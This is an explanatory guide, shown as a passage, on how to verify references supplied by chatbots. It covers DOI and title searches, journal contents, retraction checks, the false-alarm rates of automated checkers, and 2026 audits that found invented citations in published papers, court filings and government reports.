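2. Search for the exact title in a bibliographic database or library catalogue.
3. Look at the journal's table of contents for the volume in the reference.
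4. Find the passage in the source that bears on the claim.
5. Check whether the publisher has retracted the work.

Any step can pass a false reference or reject a real one, so a reader should still try the others on a reference that fails one of the first three. Asking the chatbot whether a reference is real makes little sense, because models' answers to a single such question are unreliable.

### Open the DOI

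A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication. Entering it on the DOI Foundation's website should bring up the publication's page. For example, the DOI of Tesky's account of the raccoon, "Procyon lotor, northern raccoon", ends in "feis-species-review-prlo" (PRLO is the Forest Service's code for *Procyon lotor*).

The reader has to compare the title in the reference with the title of the article the DOI leads to, because a working DOI can belong to a different paper. When Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it supplied DOIs for 33 of its 35 invented references. Twelve of the DOIs did not work, but the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so someone who checked only that a page opened would have accepted those 21 references.

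A paper can be real even if the DOI given for it is wrong. GPT-4o also gave wrong or dead DOIs for 51 of the 135 real works for which the team could check a DOI.

Many real references have no DOI. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a set of 2,526 real and faulty references to test reference-checking software. The real ones were mostly machine learning papers, and only 46% of them had a DOI. On the main part of the set, a program that tested only whether the DOI worked caught 22% of the faulty references.

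### Search for the title

Crossref holds the records that publishers file when they register DOIs, and OpenAlex is a broader index of scholarly work. PubMed covers medicine and related biology. For books, a library catalogue such as WorldCat is better than these.

"Raccoon habitat use at 2 spatial scales" (Pedlar, Fahrig and Merriam, 1997) is a real paper, which an Italian library catalogue lists in the Journal of Wildlife Management, volume 61, issue 1, pages 102–112. The record shows no DOI, so a reader has to search by title. If a chatbot wrote "two" instead of "2", a search for the whole title in quotation marks could miss the paper, but a search for "raccoon habitat use" and Pedlar would probably find it.

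Searching by author also helps when the cited title differs more from the real one. Xu and colleagues describe a published reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. Google Scholar and the computer science index DBLP returned nothing for it. After a longer search, they found a paper by the same authors at the same conference, whose title spelled out the abbreviations and had a long subtitle.

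No database is complete, so a failed search means more for some kinds of source than for others:

| Source | Why a title search may miss it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Book chapter | Catalogues often list only the book | The book's table of contents |
| Old paper | Newer databases may not include it | A library catalogue, or the reference lists of later works |
| Work in another language | The reference may translate the title | The original title, or the authors' names |
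| Letter or record in an archive | Bibliographic databases rarely cover archives | The archive's own catalogue |
| Very recent paper | Databases may not have added it yet | The website of the journal or conference |
| Web page that no longer loads | The owner moved or deleted it | The Wayback Machine |

Tesky's reference list includes a typical old paper, Robert Butterfield's "Populations, hunting pressure, and movement of Ohio raccoons", from the proceedings of a 1944 wildlife conference. Failing to find it in OpenAlex would not show that Tesky made it up.

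A search result doesn't prove that a work exists, because Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues found such a listing for an article on detecting tampered computer chips. Several papers had cited it, but the team could find no copy, and its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal. They suspect it was an internal or restricted paper. A reader should therefore look for a record that leads to an abstract, a publisher's page or a library's copy.

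### Look in the journal itself

A journal's table of contents is better evidence than a database because it should list everything in the issue. Xu and colleagues checked a reference to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 computer systems conference. Neither Google Scholar nor DBLP had it, so they went through the complete proceedings and confirmed that the conference hadn't published it.

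The made-up reference to a paper by Harwick and Osterman lists the *Journal of Wildlife Management*, volume 60, issue 3, pages 512–521. That volume exists, so a reader can check the issue's table of contents to see what is on those pages. Truxal Library's *ChatGPT Makes Stuff Up*, a guide by college librarians, warns that an invented reference may use the real volume, issue and page numbers of another article.

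Checking the journal's contents fails when the reference names the wrong journal. The distorted reference to Lotze and Anderson's account of the raccoon, described earlier, placed it in the Journal of Mammalogy. Someone who looked only there would wrongly conclude that the account doesn't exist. Linardon and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat first, and checked the journal's contents last.

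### Find the passage

A source can exist and still have nothing to do with the claim, so the reader has to open it. It helps to split the answer into separate claims first. The chatbot's answer about raccoons makes four claims: they live in woodland near water, they live in marshes, they do well on farmland, and they do well in towns.

Pedlar and colleagues measured raccoon activity at 57 sites around Ottawa, using two tracking stations at each. According to their abstract, raccoons favoured places with den trees, deciduous woodland and a lot of farmland edge, as well as patches of wood among cornfields. That supports the farmland claim and part of the woodland one. The abstract doesn't mention marshes or towns, so it shouldn't be cited for the whole answer.

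Sometimes a reader can see only the abstract. *A Hierarchical Analysis of Habitat Selection by Raccoons in Northern Indiana* (Beasley, DeVault and colleagues, 2007) links raccoons' choice of habitat to forest cover and to habitats associated with forest, such as water. Only subscribers can read the full article. A reader without access can cite the paper for what the abstract states, but not for a density or percentage that a chatbot attributes to the full text.

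Later papers can show what other researchers take from a source. *Raccoon (Procyon lotor) Activity*, a field study of raccoons in a partly fragmented landscape, cites Pedlar and colleagues for the finding that raccoons are more abundant in varied landscapes than in uniform ones. This matches the abstract of Pedlar and colleagues' paper, but researchers also cite papers carelessly, so checking later citations can't replace reading the source.

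### Check for a retraction

A retracted paper can pass all the checks described so far. Publishers usually put a retraction notice on the article's page, and PubMed labels retracted articles. The Retraction Watch database, available through Crossref, lists retractions from many publishers. A PDF downloaded before the retraction won't show it, so the reader should check the article's current page.

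This check misses problems that nobody has reported or that the publisher is still investigating. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, also points out that a publisher may retract a paper after others have cited it, for instance because its own references were invented. An author should therefore check again shortly before publishing.

### What a matching score means

Software can do the title search for a whole list of references, but it needs a rule for deciding when a record is close enough. Suppose a chatbot gives this reference:

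- Made up: Pedlar, J. H., L. Fahrig, and H. Merriam. 1997. Raccoon habitat use in urban landscapes. Journal of Wildlife Management.

The authors, year and journal belong to the real paper from Ottawa, but the title doesn't. Naser's scoring gives 60% of the weight to the share of words that the two titles have in common, and 20% each to the authors and the year:

- Shared words: raccoon, habitat, use (3)
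- All different words: raccoon, habitat, use, at, 2, spatial, scales, in, urban, landscapes (10)

score = 100 × (0.6 × 3/10 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 18 + 20 + 20 = 58

That score is below both of Naser's cut-offs, 65 for a probable match and 80 for a confirmed one, so the software would class the reference as hallucinated unless another record matched it better.

However, the verdict means only that the software found no record close enough to the reference. It doesn't show whether the model invented a paper or garbled the title of a real one. The authors and year account for 40 of the 58 points here, so the model could have learned those names and that year together and made up the title, although Naser's label for such scores, "near miss", implies a corrupted real title.

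In both cases the reader can't use the reference as written, but the score still points to the real paper, which they can open. Its abstract describes a study of rural areas, so the paper would be a poor source for a claim about raccoons in towns.

If the chatbot had changed only "2" to "two", the titles would share 6 of 8 words and the score would be 85, which counts as a confirmed match. That is sensible, since the reference still leads to the right paper.

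Each developer chooses its own cut-offs. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that also requires 80 for a verified reference, but treats 60 to 79 as a partial match and anything lower as "likely hallucinated". It combines the details differently to calculate a score, so a 58 from one program isn't the same as a 58 from another. A reader should look at the closest record the program found, as well as the verdict.

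### How CiteVerifier works

CiteVerifier, the program Xu and colleagues used for their audit, automates much of the search that a careful reader would do by hand. It first splits the reference into fields such as authors, title and year, and checks whether it has looked up the title before. If not, it runs the searches described earlier, from DBLP to the open web. If those fail, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the program repeats the search.

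The made-up title about urban landscapes is about 70% the same as the real one. CiteVerifier requires 90%, so the program would reject the made-up title unless it found a closer match.

Xu and colleagues chose the 90% cut-off because only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 90% or lower, compared with 50.3% of those written by language models.

### When most warnings are false alarms

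The same program was very reliable on one set of references and unreliable on the other. Xu and colleagues checked 400 flags in the models' answers, and 392 (98%) were correct. Of the eight references that were wrongly flagged, four were not papers, three were in few databases and one was from outside the field.

They then ran the program on about 2.2 million references from published papers. After removing text-extraction errors, they had 2,530 flagged references, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking:

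| Result of the manual check | References | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 739 | 29% |
| Valid | 1,301 | 51% |
| Website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 | 19% |

From the reported counts, CiteVerifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the real works in the models' lists and less than 0.1% of those in published papers. But about half of the models' references were invalid, compared with roughly one in 3,000 of the published ones. When nearly every reference is real, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

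The general rule is

share of flags that are correct = s × d ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of false references in the pile, d is the share of false references that the program flags, and f is the share of real ones that it flags. Suppose a program flags 90% of false references and 2% of real ones (these numbers are only for illustration). In a pile of 10,000 references, it would give these results:

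| False references in the pile | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 200 | 4% |

A flag is a strong reason to doubt a reference that a chatbot gave from memory, but mainly a reason to look again at one in a published article's bibliography.

Kim and colleagues applied the same reasoning to language models that check references without search. If 2% of the references were false, only about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model by this measure, would be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the false references, compared with Gemini's 48%, but it also wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones, compared with Gemini's 5%, so only about 10% of its flags would be correct.

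Even with up to five database searches per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the faulty references but also flagged 48% of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or its details contradict a record, and leaving other doubtful cases to a person. Their system, which sends only uncertain references to a language model, caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones. They developed part of it alongside the test, so they treat these results as an upper limit on its performance.

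### Free checkers

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, which ranged from wrong details to works they couldn't trace:

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
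| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged about 73% of the problem references and 75% of the good ones, so its warnings were no better than chance. Its developer designed it for papers in one conference format, which may explain this. RefChecker missed only one problem reference, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the tools could easily rank differently in another test.

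The main advantage of automated reference checkers is speed. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a program that searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and returns results within seconds. A reader with fifty references could run them through such a tool and check the flagged ones by hand.

A real reference can fail an automated check for ordinary reasons. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of references in several large collections of papers, found that real references most often went unmatched because the source wasn't academic or the software had misread the title. Organisers of the machine learning conference ICLR (2026) report that their checker flagged papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. At least three people looked at each submission with flagged references before the organisers acted on it.

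Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had a different title in another version, and one was missing a word ("Unseen" instead of "Cite Unseen").

### Judging a reference by its text alone

Naser's classifier, mentioned earlier, was trained on the text of references and needs no database. Its 27 features include the length of the title, how recent the year is and whether there is a DOI. The best version classified 79% of references correctly. Always answering "real" would have been right for 58%, the share of verified references in the data.

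On models left out of its training, it scored from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Naser suggests using it to decide which references to look up first, and estimates that this could cut database searches by 40% to 60%.

The classifier can't replace the search, though. The real 1997 raccoon paper and its made-up variant have the same authors, year and journal, and their titles are almost equally long. The classifier was also trained on Naser's strict count, in which many "hallucinated" references were real works with wrong details, so a low score may mean only that a reference looks untidy.

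### When a reference fails, search for the claim

If a reference fails the existence checks, the claim may still be true. Replacing the reference with the real paper that has the most similar title is unreliable, because a similar title is weak evidence of what the paper found. For example, the real title closest to the made-up one about urban landscapes belongs to a study of rural Ottawa.

A better approach is to forget the reference and search for the claim. The search terms should be neutral: "raccoon habitat" or "*Procyon lotor* habitat" can turn up evidence for and against the chatbot's answer, whereas "raccoons live near water" will mostly find pages that agree. The reader can then open the most promising results and look for each part of the claim. A search on raccoon habitat could turn up these sources:

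| Source | Woodland near water | Marshes | Farmland | Towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedlar and colleagues (abstract) | Woodland only | No | Yes | No |
| *Raccoon spatial requirements and multi-scale habitat selection* (abstract) | Yes | No | No | No |
| *The Raccoon (Procyon lotor) as a Neozoon in Europe* (introduction) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| State of Maine's *Raccoon* | Woodland only | Yes, as wetlands | Yes | Yes, as suburbs |
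| Tesky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as suburbs |

Tesky's account supports the whole answer, so the search can stop there if the reader only needs a reliable source for the answer.

The user in the raccoon conversation asked for scientific papers, however, and Tesky's account is a government review. The European article is also a review, and it covers everything except marshes. The reader can look for the original evidence through Tesky's references. The account cites *Wild Mammals of North America*, a 1982 book edited by Joseph Chapman and George Feldhamer, for its main statements about habitat. The best place to look for the book is a library catalogue, and the reader would then need to find the passage on raccoons.

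Some claims turn out to have no source. If the chatbot had given the made-up figure of 84 raccoons per square kilometre in city parks, a search might lead to Animal Diversity Web's figure of up to 69 in suburbs. That page doesn't support 84, so the reader should use the suburban figure, labelled as such, or leave the density out.

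## What happens when invented references go unchecked?

Suppose a biologist asks a chatbot for background reading on raccoons and copies the reference to the made-up paper by Harwick and Osterman into a manuscript. If no co-author, reviewer or editor looks it up, the journal publishes a reference to a study that nobody carried out, where other people can copy it. Audits from 2026 found invented references in a small but fast-growing share of published papers, though their totals differ widely.

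### Why one audit found 4,046 and another 146,932

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit as a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. It covers 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million carried a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to a paper's record in PubMed. Software fetched each record and compared it with the reference. If the two didn't match, the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited work. If none of them had it, the team counted the reference as invented.

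Researchers reviewing published biomedical papers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the detection system's precision as 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged was probably not invented. The researchers did not estimate how many invented references the system missed.

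The other audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. Most are preprints, which authors post online before peer review, and the rest are a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers. Software searched for every title, but the researchers did not try to decide which of the unmatched references were invented. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out:

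invented references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT) × number of references

For August 2025, this gave the following estimates:

| Collection | Rise in unmatched share | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
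| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year, the researchers arrived at 146,932 invented references for 2025.

In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of the 0.27% in the other audit. The two audits cover different periods and collections, but that explains only part of the gap, because nearly two thirds of the other audit's August estimate comes from PubMed Central, the library Topaz and colleagues searched. (The 8,140 must have been scaled up from the 10% sample, since 0.27% of one month's references in the sample would be only about 800.)

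The PubMed identifier is probably the main reason. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed record, so an invented reference could enter the Lancet audit only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it. The audit left out the 23% of references without an identifier, where invented ones should be much more common. If nearly all the invented references were in that group, about 1.2% of the group would have to be invented to produce an overall rate of 0.27% (0.27 ÷ 0.23). That is quite possible, so the two audits don't contradict each other.

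If authors have also begun citing more real works that the databases miss, the method behind the larger figure, 146,932, counts those works as invented. That figure is best read as a rough estimate for four large collections, and the 4,046 as a minimum for one part of the biomedical literature.

### False references before ChatGPT

Xu and colleagues checked references from 56,381 papers published at eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. They found 739 invalid references in 604 papers. They could not trace 603 of these references, while the other 136 were to real works but had wrong details.

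Between 2020 and 2024, the share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%, with an average of 0.89%. The papers from 2020 and 2021 predate ChatGPT, so people must have made errors at about this rate without it. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61%, or about 235 of 14,607 papers. At the earlier average, about 130 of them would have had an invalid reference.

Copying explains some of the older errors. Xu and colleagues found that the wrong AugMix title probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Another wrong title appeared in seven papers. Long before chatbots, Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to study copying, since several authors are unlikely to make the same typing error independently. They estimated that authors copy a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers without consulting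 the original.

Medical journals had a similar problem. Topaz and colleagues cite reviews that found errors in about one in four references, according to CIDRAP.

### How strong is the case against AI?

The timing of the rise and the wording of the papers are both consistent with AI use as a cause. Both large audits show the steepest rise starting in mid-2024, and biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated AI use from the language of arXiv abstracts and found more unmatched references in the subfields with more AI-assisted writing (r = 0.44). Individual papers showed the same pattern.

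This is strong circumstantial evidence that language models caused most of the rise, but it can't show where any particular reference came from. Authors who rely heavily on AI may also be more hurried or less careful in other ways. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts, as possible explanations. In one surgical journal, they found 11 papers from 2025 that shared two core authors and contained 15 invented references in total. Paper mills may well use chatbots, though, so the paper mill and language model explanations overlap.

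Most affected papers contain only a few false references. In the Lancet audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. That looks more like authors accepting a few suggestions without checking them than like chatbots writing whole papers. One exception is a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, in which 18 of 30 checked references were invented and credited to real urologists.

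Less experienced authors seem more at risk of publishing invented references. On arXiv, the last authors on papers with unmatched references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers. Someone with less experience would find it harder to notice that a supposed classic in their field doesn't exist.

### Why so few people notice

Of the 94 researchers who gave usable answers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% admitted pasting in formatted references without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected an invented one. Most respondents (91.5%) put the main responsibility on authors, which may help explain why reviewers don't check more thoroughly.

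The sample is small. People also tend to exaggerate their own diligence, so the true share who skip the check could be higher than 41.5%. In the same survey, 86.7% reported verifying their references, which is hard to reconcile with 41.5% skipping the check.

Screening catches some invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8% of invented references still got through. The researchers also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions. Some were probably real works that the software had missed, which editors had no reason to remove, so journals may catch a slightly larger share of invented references than this figure suggests.

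Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the Lancet audit by the time the team checked, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. The university also says that some of the false citations have already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

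### Courts, archives and governments

In the best-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline filed a brief in New York in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* cites an April 2026 report in The New York Times in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, blamed AI "hallucinations" for errors in a court filing. Courts have one advantage over journals, because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up every case.

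Archives get requests for documents that never existed. In late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that chatbots were inventing references to archive records, and pointed out that a failed search didn't mean it was withholding anything. Archivists can't prove that a document never existed, and their catalogues may be incomplete, so each request can take a long time to settle.

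Governments and international bodies have published invented references. The US government's 2025 report on children's health contained some, and officials played them down, according to a Science article cited in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. A World Bank paper on obesity contained at least 14, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Readers may reasonably treat such reports as authoritative, and few will check the bibliography.

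### Bans, rejections and retractions

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Tay wrote that after the ban, these authors could post only work that a peer-reviewed venue had accepted. By July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was describing a more flexible version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only some have to submit peer-reviewed work first. That restriction typically ends after three such papers.

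All co-authors normally share the penalty, unless someone added them without their consent. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

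The number of papers makes that doubt reasonable. Gault (2026) reports that the server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In October the server limited each author to two new submissions a month and three active ones. It still received about 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may eventually give the volunteer moderators more time per paper, but it does not directly check references.

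Conferences and publishers have their own rules on invented references. The organisers of ICLR, a machine learning conference, warned against them in their 2026 guidelines and screened submissions. Taylor & Francis sends manuscripts with doubtful references back to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are doubtful. PLOS is considering screening for all its journals. It doesn't automatically treat an invented reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

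Editors and researchers disagree about whether to retract published papers that contain invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argued in The Lancet that publishers should retract all of them, because they think this would make authors check more carefully. Topaz and David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on what the reference supports. If the biologist had cited Harwick and Osterman in passing for the fact that raccoons live near water, a correction would be enough, because Tesky's account could replace the reference. If the paper's population estimate depended on their data, nothing could replace it. Retracting the paper in both cases might deter careless authors, but would also remove some sound research.

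### Is this the wrong thing to count?

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet audit "simplistic" because it gave a passing reference the same weight as one that a paper's conclusions depend on. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented.

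Even with web search, leading models often cite real pages that don't support their claims, and searching for titles can't detect this. There is also some evidence of bias. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* examined the real references in papers that also contained unmatched ones, and found that they favoured more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in similar papers did. If AI tools chose many of those references, they may be steering readers towards people who are already prominent. The invented references showed the same bias. When they named real researchers, those researchers had published 68.8% more than the ones named in comparable real references.

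Nobody has measured how much of the misuse of real sources in published papers comes from AI, and people misused sources long before AI existed. Invented references are much easier to identify, and finding one suggests that the author may not have read the other references either.

### Do later models learn the false references?

A search-augmented chatbot may retrieve a false reference, or a new model may learn it in training.

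Google Scholar has a growing number of false entries, and some false records even come with a working DOI. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes how researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw searched for names that models often give to imaginary experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. They found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository where anyone can upload a document and get a DOI. The records cite nonexistent journals and carry false publication dates. A reader who only opened the DOI and compared the titles would accept them, and so might a chatbot. Academic search tools rarely invent references, but Tay warns that this won't protect their users if false records get into the tools' databases.

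The evidence that models learn false references in training is much weaker. Xu and colleagues and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* both warn that models trained on published papers may reproduce the false references in them, but neither tests this. What is known about repetition suggests that most false references would have little effect on a model. Models often fail to recall real papers with dozens of citations, so they are unlikely to memorise a made-up raccoon paper from one reference list. They are much more likely to memorise the wrong AugMix title, which has 220 citations. Researchers could test this by taking a false reference that became common in a known year and checking whether models trained on later text produce it more often than models trained on earlier text.
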